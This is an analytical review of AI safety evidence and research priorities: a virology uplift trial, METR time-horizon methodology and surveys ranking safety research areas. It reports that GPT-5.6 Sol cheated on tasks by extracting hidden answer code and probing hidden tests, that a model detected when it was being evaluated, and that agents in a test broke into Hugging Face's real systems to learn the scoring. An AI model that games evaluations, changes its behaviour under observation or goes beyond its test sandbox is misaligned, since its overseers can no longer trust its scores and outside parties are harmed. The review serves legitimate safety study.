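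The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks modelled on reverse genetics, which means making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They used harmless versions of the real materials. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from. The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

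Four of the 77 people with AI managed this (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A reader might conclude that AI doesn't help novices make viruses. The difference between the groups has this approximate 95% interval:

difference = 0.052 − 0.066 = −0.014

standard error = √(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) = 0.038

interval = −0.014 ± (1.96 × 0.038) = −0.088 to 0.061

So the result is compatible with AI having lowered the success rate by about 9 percentage points or raised it by about 6, which would nearly double a rate of 6.6%. The formula is rough when only nine people succeed, and a method better suited to small counts gives about −10 to +7 points. Hong and colleagues report the result as a ratio of success rates, 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

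When the researchers chose the size of the trial, they expected far more people to succeed, assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Given how few people finished, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them.

Hong and colleagues therefore also analysed the results of all five tasks together. The AI group had done better on four of them. In cell culture, for example, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. Their statistical model allows AI to help more with some tasks than others, but pulls the estimates for the different tasks towards each other. It also accounts for differences in participants' ability. They estimate that AI multiplies the success rate on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62),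 with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. For the core sequence as a whole, the estimate is 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35).

This analysis is post hoc, meaning that the researchers chose it after seeing the trial's results. Choosing an analysis at that stage makes it easy to settle on one that gives a more interesting answer. The researchers had a good reason for another analysis, though, and the alternative models they tried gave broadly similar averages. A bigger problem is that the average pools different tasks, using evidence from cell culture, where most people succeeded, to estimate AI's effect on tasks where hardly anyone did. An attacker has to get through every stage, including the hardest. The AI models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for assembling DNA, and better help with growing cells wouldn't fix that.

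The results fit the cautious claim that mid-2025 models brought no enormous improvement under the trial's conditions. Both the main comparison and the pooled estimate put the upper limit at about 2.6 times, which is too low to fit the claim that the models made novices many times more likely to complete the sequence.

The results don't support the claim that AI gave no help, because the intervals are too wide. There were also signs that it did help. The AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner, and a larger share of it got through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

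The claim that today's AI doesn't help novices make viruses also fails, mainly because the models tested are old. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case for frontier models. Newer models, or the same models with better tools, might help more. The participants also had only four hours of training, and novices may now be better at using the models.

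Other limitations affect what the success rates mean. The researchers supplied the laboratory and its contents, simplified some of the work and let people do the tasks separately. This probably made success easier for both groups, so the 5–7% doesn't estimate how many novices could make a virus on their own. The effect on the comparison between the groups is harder to guess, because AI might have been useful for planning the project and finding suppliers, and the trial didn't test either.

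The discussion of weaknesses omits three more limitations, though the methods section contains the facts. Participants weren't allowed to study between sessions, as a determined attacker surely would. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the trial may overstate the help available from an ordinary public chatbot. One funder, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry body for AI developers and had a representative on the advisory board. A reviewer should know this, even though the funders had no authority over the design, according to Hong and colleagues, and a null result from a randomised trial with blinded assessors is hard to arrange deliberately.

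The trial also gives no information about trained biologists, who can recognise a bad answer and ask a better question, because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

AI helped novices much more in computer-based tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer by about four and raised their accuracy from roughly 5% to over 17%. The two results are compatible because answering biology questions and keeping cells alive are different skills. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A developer might therefore overestimate what novices could do in 2025 by relying only on written tests, or underestimate what they can do now by relying only on the laboratory trial.

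### How METR fits a time horizon

METR's time horizons are among the most widely cited measurements of AI progress, and people use them to support several claims about risk. Some of these claims are about one model, such as whether it could automate AI research, while others are about the trend, such as how soon any model could do so.

For most of 2026, until an update in November, METR used a suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled people attempt a task under timed conditions, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For 29% of the tasks it had no usable timings and relied on an expert's value instead, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. An AI system then attempts each task several times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

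P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person. METR chooses the h and β that best fit each AI system's successes and failures. When t equals h, the formula gives one-half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, which is close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours.

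A 50% horizon of 12 hours doesn't mean that the system can work unsupervised for 12 hours, or that a company could hand it any 12-hour job. Companies need much higher reliability for some work. One of the method's main authors explained in a January note for METR (2026) that METR can't measure a 99% horizon directly, because doing so would require about 300 very varied tasks of each length, almost none of them faulty.

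A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks of similar length, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance of completing each 12-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

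### Too few long tasks, and a mistake in the fit

This suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, and METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The best systems could do most of the tasks, so their horizons depended heavily on a few results on the longest ones. About 15% of the tasks were public. When METR left these out, the horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model had done very well on a handful of AI research tasks. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on any of them.

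In March, METR (2026) explained a mistake it had just corrected. Its fitting procedure had penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. For a strong system, a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

Failures on easy tasks can flatten the curve too. METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this hypothetical system is better than the real one. Without the easy failures, the fitted curve was steeper and dropped to 50% sooner.

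The task lengths are noisy. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of the true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Tasks are more likely to land at the top of the range if their length was overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best systems. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. When METR combined this correction with several other ways of fitting the curve, with and without the public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon came out between about five and eight hours.

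The claim that this model has a 12-hour horizon is therefore much weaker, but the evidence still supports the claim that it can complete many software tasks that take a skilled person several hours. The horizon of the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 was estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so rankings based on small differences in horizon mostly reflect noise.

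Claims about the trend are less sensitive to errors in task length. If METR had overestimated every task length by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3.

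The trend still depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89. An error that affects long tasks more than short ones could also distort the trend, and most of the long tasks lack human timings. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, and asked METR for the data. The claim that horizons have grown exponentially holds despite these problems, but a forecast that depends on whether they double every three months or every four has little support.

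### Whether human time measures difficulty for AI

A precise time horizon could still be a poor measure of what people want to know. Nguyen and Fithian examined its construct validity by estimating how hard each task is for AI and comparing this with how long the task takes a person. Among tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones are barely harder for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

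This matters most for comparisons with older models. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, so part of the rise since then came from crossing the flat region. Recent models are well past it. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they suggest publishing how human time relates to AI difficulty alongside the horizons, especially as METR adds longer tasks.

External validity is weaker because the 228 tasks are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check, whereas most jobs depend on background knowledge and other people. When METR applied the method to other domains, horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that systems manage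 much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmark implies. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published the same detail, so the gap might be smaller there.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of November 2026, addressed some of these weaknesses by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Someone who wants to know whether AI can take over AI research should give such results a lot of weight, because choosing what to test is a large part of that research and automatic scoring hardly measures it.

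### Three horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates. The model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than for any other public model in the same test set-up.

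| How METR treats the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

Each method has a predictable bias. Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model the same credit for finding a hole in the test as for doing the work. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the top of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

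METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, but some conclusions relevant to risk hold whichever one is closest to the truth. The model can complete many self-contained software tasks that take a skilled person several hours, since even the bottom of the lowest interval is five hours. Its operators can't trust a good test score without checking how the model got it. And nobody can use this suite alone to show that the model is too weak to be dangerous, because all three results allow for horizons beyond the 16 hours that the suite can measure reliably.

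Other conclusions depend on the scoring. GPT-5.6 Sol looks much like other leading models of early 2026 if its time horizon is 11.3 hours, but at 270 hours it would already have passed the one-month horizon (167 working hours) that METR's original long-run trend put in 2030. A forecaster who entered the time horizon as a single data point would get a very different date for automated AI research depending on which number they used.

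METR concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and didn't reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but it doesn't follow from the time horizon, so a reviewer has to judge it on that other evidence.

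An imprecise measurement can still be useful. In an earlier case, METR gave an interval of 75 to 350 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon. The top of that interval is almost five times the bottom, but METR didn't need a more exact figure to judge the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors.

The cheating itself is harder to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported so much misbehaviour, since this suggests that the company would also notice something worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the model might have learnt to avoid detection. An outside tester who sees only the finished model can't tell whether a lower rate of cheating is good or bad news. METR says that finding out would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

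### Whether candour should raise trust

Machine-learning researchers have had few incentives to be frank about weaknesses. In 2021 NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, introduced a checklist that encouraged authors to discuss their work's limitations. A year later, Smith and colleagues knew of no major machine-learning venue that required a limitations section. They worked with 30 researchers to develop guided exercises for finding and describing limitations, and saw evidence that researchers fear reviewers will use an honest account against them. Earlier work on biomedicine, which they cite, describes a similar belief that too much openness lowers a paper's chances of acceptance.

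Authors have reasons not to disclose limitations, so a paper that states none isn't likely to have fewer than one that lists many. A reader who prefers the paper with none listed is rewarding nondisclosure. Yu and colleagues found in their review that safety benchmark papers often don't state their limitations.

A stated limitation can affect a reader's trust in the claim and her trust in the authors differently. If she learns of a serious weakness she hadn't thought of, she should believe the claim less, but she may reasonably trust the authors more when they report something she can't check. If she had already spotted the weakness in the methods section, the authors' admission shouldn't lower her confidence in the claim any further.

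How authors write about a limitation is also informative. Smith and colleagues describe three common styles, drawn from earlier research. In a confessional, authors beg reviewers to forgive the flaws. In a dismissal, they mention a flaw only to say that it doesn't matter. In a reflection, they explain how the uncertainty affects their findings. A conference checklist can't do much to prevent the first two, because an author can tick the box with either.

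One sign that researchers have thought seriously about a limitation is that it changed their claim. METR put its warning about measurements above 16 hours on the same page as the chart, and refused to endorse any of its numbers for GPT-5.6 Sol. Hong and colleagues do nearly as well. They say the trial was too small, and they report both the null result and the possible benefit in their abstract. But they also suggest that their upper limit of 2.6 times can be a basis for policy discussions, and a post-hoc average for tasks with 2025 models is weak support for that.

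A paper that is candid about one weakness may still leave out others. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* accepts that METR was open about its unrealistic tasks, but complains that it was less open about timing a very small and biased sample of its peers. METR's website now describes these people as skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, mostly from leading universities. The direction of this bias depends on the comparison, since timing less skilled workers would lengthen the horizons and timing the top engineers at AI companies would shorten them. Omissions can also make a result look weaker. METR left failed human attempts out of its task lengths, and ErnestScribbler found that including them would raise horizons by 28–47%.

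Readers sometimes have no way to weigh a limitation that a paper states. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. An official who wants to rely on METR's conclusions has to trust METR's judgement or persuade Anthropic to show her the evidence.

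## Comparing a paper with other research: what safety researchers put first

Even if a paper's research would reduce existential risk, it competes for funding with other work that would too, and safety researchers disagree about which kinds of work should come first.

### Theory, experiments and interpretability

People who put theory first, such as the founders of the Alignment Journal, want results that will still hold for systems nobody has built yet. *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) gives a calculation that helps explain why experiments may not be enough. If people will use an AI procedure a million times, they have to be about 99.99994% sure that each use is safe to be just 55% sure that none ends in disaster. Reaching that confidence through testing alone would take millions of runs without a disaster, under the same conditions as the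 real uses.

Theoretical research is slow, however. Critch credited the research group MIRI with about half of the world's progress on agent foundations, the study of what an agent is and how it makes decisions. In January 2024 MIRI said alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time and turned to persuading governments to halt the development of more powerful AI. Critch values agent foundations mainly as an education. He thinks it does more than any other area to expose faulty assumptions about safety, and he recommends applying its lessons to more practical subjects such as interpretability.

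Experiments on current models give answers within weeks, so researchers can quickly drop ideas that fail. Hendrycks and a co-author limited their list of priorities to problems that machine-learning experiments can address. They gave honesty, aversion to power and moral decision-making the top mark for both importance and neglectedness, and a middling mark for tractability, so the ratings wouldn't help a funder choose between the three. The list also includes objections, for example that experiments on honesty often goad a model into lying in a contrived situation, and that a future model might learn to evade today's lie detectors. Experimenters can reply that they can make the situations more realistic as models improve, and that nobody can run tests on a system that doesn't exist.

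Automation has changed this argument. Chen and colleagues' agents beat experienced researchers at fixing ten well-understood failures, so people should probably spend less time on such problems and more on failures nobody can measure yet. Somebody also has to check the agents' work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint statement with more than 100 contributors, lists this as a priority because leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI.

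The most ambitious interpretability researchers want to fully understand how a neural network produces its answers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for this in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He hopes for something like a brain scan for AI, which could reveal a tendency to lie or seek power even in a model that passes every other test.

That year Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind moved away from such ambitions. The team had worked on sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into features a person can try to interpret. When the team used them to detect harmful requests, a much simpler method did better, so it gave them lower priority. The team later explained its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists along with the earlier negative results. The researchers now start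 from a safety problem, try the simplest method that might solve it, and measure whether it helped.

The drawback is that a simple detector may work without anybody knowing why, and then fail on a more capable model. But a full explanation of a model is no use if it comes after the model has caused harm. For a reviewer, the change means that a paper which finds an interesting structure inside a network should now also help someone do a task, such as catching a lie, better than they could with a method that takes less work.

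### Measuring the danger

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan et al., 2025) recommends that funders with less than $10 million to spend over two years pay for independent tests of dangerous capabilities, tools for overseeing AI, and environments for testing groups of agents. Capability tests give governments and companies time to prepare. They need to be independent because a developer that has to meet a regulatory standard may have an incentive to understate what its model can do.

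However, the results of these tests are becoming harder to trust, because some models can now detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. According to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, the testing organisation Apollo Research found that Claude 4.6's output mentioned being tested so often that the tests could not give reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned. Evaluators hope to remove the clues that reveal a test and to watch for suspicious behaviour while it runs. Even an imperfect test may be better than none, since companies will release models anyway.

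Tests can also cause the harm they are meant to detect. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. Research on secure test environments, which had looked like routine engineering, now protects people outside the laboratory.

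The case for funding forecasting is weaker, as the dispute over its funding showed. Yet the area that ranked highest in O'Brien and colleagues' survey was largely about forecasting which abilities will appear as models grow.

### Slowing development

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that governments should agree to stop the race to superintelligence, because nobody knows how to make such a system safe. In their view, a paper that improves safety techniques a little is worth much less than one that helps bring about a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower progress rather than a halt. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate.

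Slowing development makes the rest of safety research more valuable if researchers would use the extra time well. But a company or country that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else, but the other two steps need agreements that rivals can check.

Technical research could help with those agreements. The 2026 Singapore Consensus lists hardware mechanisms that would let companies or even states prove they were keeping a commitment without revealing their secrets. Any agreement about the pace of AI development would also need a way to measure that pace, so studies of acceleration like Cunningham and colleagues' are more useful now than when hardly any AI company leaders were talking about slowing down.

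### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that superintelligence should not dominate the agenda. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform society over decades, because organisations are slow to change how they work. They regard catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk and put more weight on harms that are already visible and on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from shocks.

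Slow progress is only part of their argument. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the person asking is a marketer or a fraudster, so better alignment won't prevent the fraud, but an email provider that scans for suspicious messages might. Such defences work whichever model the fraudster uses, including one he has downloaded and stripped of its safeguards.

Critics can object that resilience works for harms society can recover from, which excludes extinction. The events of 2026 also make it harder to assume that society will have decades to adapt, but they don't clearly refute Narayanan and Kapoor. The facts of the attack on Hugging Face fit both sides' accounts of it. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor could describe it as a failure of ordinary security that better barriers and monitoring would have prevented, while Yudkowsky and Soares's supporters see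 an early case of AI systems pursuing a goal in ways their makers never intended.

Resilience has gained support among people who do expect very dangerous systems. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a meeting that April with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It covered risk assessment, safer development, and the control of systems in use. After a second meeting in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, the contributors added societal resilience as a fourth area because growing misuse and malfunctions showed that prevention wasn't enough. It includes faster repair of software weaknesses, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and systems for reporting incidents. A paper on any of these could be a priority both for people who expect superintelligence soon and for those who don't expect it at all.

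### Critch's ratings

Critch and Krueger had declined to rank the research directions in their 2020 survey. Later that year Critch scored ten existing research areas himself, out of 10, for their helpfulness to existential safety, their educational value and their neglect. He called the scores entirely subjective. This is a selection:

| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
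|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning human preferences | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Training several agents together | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

Fairness scored six times as high as preference learning, which many researchers consider central to alignment. Critch explained this by pointing to "governance demands", his term for social and political pressures on companies to make AI produce or avoid certain effects on society. A company can easily dismiss a demand if the technology to meet it is ten years away. It has a much weaker excuse once researchers have published a method that works, and a government can then reasonably write the demand into law. Critch thought preparing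 such methods in advance was the most important thing a computer scientist could do for existential safety. He added that researchers mustn't exaggerate how complete their solutions are.

Fairness research scored well because it meets a demand that already existed, and so makes regulating AI in general look more achievable. Computational social choice, which uses algorithms to turn many people's preferences into a group decision, scored higher because Critch expected a future demand for it. He thought that once companies could build powerful AI that did what its user wanted, they would sell it widely, and society might then become too fast and complicated for people to follow. Other algorithms would have to keep those AI systems accountable to people, and somebody would have to decide whose wishes these algorithms should serve.

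The low scores reflect a worry that preference learning and robustness help companies release products sooner, which leaves less time to negotiate treaties on the use of AI. Critch extended this to alignment research as a whole, describing contributions to it as "generally unhelpful to existential safety" except as education. He was concerned, as in his survey with Krueger, that aligning single systems with single users doesn't address how large numbers of them will interact. The later argument that people could gradually lose their influence starts from a similar concern.

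Critch's neglect scores reflect more than how few people work in an area. In 2020 he gave human–robot interaction a 4 for neglect, but said he would have given it a 3 based on the field's size alone. He scored it higher because he wanted most AI researchers to move into it.

### Objections to the ratings

Paul Christiano, who had led research at OpenAI on training models with human feedback, disputed the low score for robustness. His disagreement with Critch depends on how a company decides to release a product. In Christiano's model, the company weighs several qualities together. For example, it might release a system when its scores for reliability and speed add up to 10. If robustness research makes reliability easier to achieve, the company might release a system that scores 8 for reliability and 2 for speed instead of one that scores 6 and 4, which would give the public a safer system.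 Critch replied that reliability matters so much to companies that it is roughly the only factor. In his model, the company releases the system as soon as reliability reaches 6, so the research only leads to an earlier release.

An economist could help settle this by studying what companies did with past gains in reliability. If companies kept some of the gain as extra safety, Critch's score of 1 is too low. If they used all of it to release products earlier, a robustness paper could be excellent science and still do almost nothing for existential safety.

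Christiano also thought that Critch had overlooked the usual argument for alignment. AI systems might end up trying to do things that nobody wants, which would be very bad if they were much more competent than people. Developers could reduce this danger if they could control what their systems were trying to do. A method that aligns AI with one person could also work for a company or a government, so existing institutions might use it to manage many systems at once.

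Critch answered that giving everyone a more powerful assistant doesn't automatically make society safer, and might worsen its conflicts. He wanted developers to build systems that fit into society from the start, with a structure that outsiders can inspect and recognise as fair. By then he thought an existential catastrophe was most likely to come from problems other than individual misaligned systems.

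Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that preference learning and robustness, which Critch each gave 1 out of 10, matter by Critch's own standard. A governance demand usually takes the form "make your system satisfy property P", where P is something vague such as fairness. To meet it, a developer has to work out which behaviour satisfies P, train the system to behave that way, and check that it still does so in unfamiliar conditions. The training uses methods very close to preference learning, and the check is robustness research. Nisan, another commenter, added that better alignment methods could lead governments to consider it reasonable to ban products that do what nobody wants.

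Shah's objection seems right about individual papers. If a preference-learning paper lets a regulator require something that was previously impossible, it passes Critch's test. But the objection doesn't address Critch's worry about speed, since the same method may help a company release its next model earlier. A reviewer would have to compare the two effects for each method.

Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP, thought Critch was too ready to assume that governance demands are good. Established companies sometimes influence regulation to keep out competitors, and governments sometimes regulate activities they don't understand. Critch still thought early rules on data and fairness were valuable because they started the process of public oversight, but he agreed that researchers should concentrate on legitimate demands.

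Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, distinguished between aligning one AI system with one user and aligning all AI systems with society. If researchers solve only the first problem, a small group might take absolute power. Which problem deserves more work depends on how hard each one is, how quickly each would be solved by default, whether progress on one needs progress on the other, and how bad rule by a small group would be. She wasn't convinced that Critch had shown society-wide alignment should be the main focus.

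Part of Critch's forecast has come true. Preference learning became popular, as he predicted. Training on human feedback also helped turn language models into products that millions of people use, which supports his view that the area would speed up releases. Christiano and Shah can point out that the same training made models much better at doing what people ask, and nobody knows how safe today's models would be without it.

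### What specialists said in 2025

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to give funders a more systematic ranking than one person's scores. Between December 2024 and March 2025 they invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research, and 53 replied. Each person rated only areas in which they had expertise, scoring importance and tractability on five-point scales. An area was important if solving its main problems would greatly reduce the risk of an AI disaster that killed more than 100 people or cost more than $10 billion, and tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's two average scores to get a "promise" score out of 25.

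| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| Overseeing and monitoring agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 | 16 |
| Testing and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 | 7–8 |
| Access control for AI systems | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 4 |
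| Embedded agency, a branch of agent foundations | 3.55 | 3.09 | 10.96 | 11 |
| Analysing features and circuits inside models | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 | 6–7 |

The top-ranked area could easily lose its place because only three people rated its importance. If a fourth had given it 3 out of 5, its average importance would have fallen to 4.5 and its promise to about 19.1, and it would have tied for fourth. The score for monitoring agents is more dependable, since nine people rated it and mostly agreed. But different people rated different areas, so a gap between two areas' scores may partly reflect how generous their specialists were.

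Specialists gave high scores, with little disagreement, to testing and applying interpretability methods. They gave much lower scores to interpretability work that analyses features and circuits, and disagreed about it more than about almost any other area. This difference fits what Nanda's team did later that year. A reviewer who only asked whether "interpretability" was a priority would miss it.

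The survey's definitions also favour some kinds of work. A disaster that kills 101 people counts as much as one that kills everyone, so the survey doesn't directly rank areas by their effect on existential risk. The two-year limit counts against theoretical work that might take a decade. Several security problems, such as access control and protecting a model's weights from theft, scored high on importance but low on tractability. O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger programmes over two to five years for such work. A low promise score may therefore mean only that an area needs more than $10 million.

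O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left governance and social research out of their ranking, and excluded 29 technical areas because too few people had rated them. Those 29 include tests of whether AI can automate AI research, and methods for preventing AI from concentrating power. Both subjects became much more prominent in 2026. Their absence from the ranking isn't evidence that specialists thought them unimportant.

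### Joint statements and surveys in 2026

The 2026 Singapore Consensus has contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, as well as from universities and government institutes. Their agreement is valuable because the group includes competing American and Chinese developers. But the organisers revised the text until it captured points of broad agreement, so readers can't tell from it how many contributors would rank one problem above another. It also leaves out policy research.

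Within those limits, it identifies three needs that had become more pressing since 2025: preventing and withstanding misuse, making openly downloadable models safer, and overseeing systems that resist oversight. On loss of control, it calls for better evaluations, ways to keep models' written reasoning honest and readable, and measures of how far AI has automated AI research. It also warns that a new method isn't always what a problem needs. Existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and for sexual abuse images of children, the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that users can't remove. For problems like these, studying why companies don't use a method may do more good than developing another one.

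Leaders and prominent thinkers in work on existential risk answered another survey in February 2026, before a meeting they were attending. Of the 59 whose answers became public, 43 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship. On average they wanted slightly less for preventing misaligned AI from taking over, but those who expected AI to be able to automate most jobs by 2032 leaned towards more, while those who expected it later leaned towards less. Respondents could also choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy and policy came near the top, while technical safety research came tenth out of 14, with 15% choosing it.

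The survey asked where extra money should go, and technical research already received a large share. The other 85% could therefore have considered technical research the more important field and still thought governance more neglected.

The sample is also far from neutral. Commenters pointed out that the organisers had invited people mainly from one part of the safety community, and that some had read memos before answering that urged more work on human takeover. The organisers thought the memos' influence was fairly small. Some respondents may also have asked for more of everything, while others assumed a fixed budget and took money from one problem to give to another.

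*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed a wider group of 272 experts in several countries. It asked how severe the risks were, who was vulnerable to them and who was responsible for them, but not whether anyone could reduce them. The experts disagreed most about extreme outcomes and about subjects such as misalignment and the centralisation of power, where there is no past record for estimating probabilities. A high ranking in the survey is a reason to look for useful research on a risk, but the best available project might still achieve little for the effort.

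Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* separates importance from cost-effectiveness. The most cost-effective priorities are basic shared resources, such as common ways to assess systems and respond to incidents. The most important ones tend to need governments, large partnerships or deep technical research, and many are among the hardest to carry out. A small foundation and a national government could therefore sensibly fund different things from the same list.

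### Where the rankings agree

Several of these sources support work on overseeing agents and on finding abilities or intentions that a model hides. Interpretability ranks well when it helps with these tasks. Researchers also increasingly expect groups of agents to cause problems. Critch gave a low score to research that trains agents together, since companies could use it to release fleets of machines, but he thought that most existential risk from AI would come from the complicated behaviour of many systems. In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, every area on interactions between agents ranked in the top 30. The concern looks less theoretical because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised.

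Safety researchers disagree over long-term theory, and over whether the next dollar should go to technical work or to politics. Some of the disagreement is about what "alignment" means. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes making AI reliable at its tasks, making its effects on society good, and preventing AI from taking over. These aims can conflict. A method that stops a model from making things up improves its reliability and may reduce misinformation. But it also makes the model more competent, so someone worried about takeover might oppose it unless it came with extra safeguards. Researchers with different aims could all call a paper on this method an alignment paper and still rank it quite differently.

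Some researchers doubt that so much comparison is worthwhile. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews, a few interviewees said the field spends too much time on theories of how its work will have an impact. They have a point when the choice is between two similar experiments, since trying both may take less time than ranking them. But a funder choosing between a laboratory and a policy institute has to compare them.

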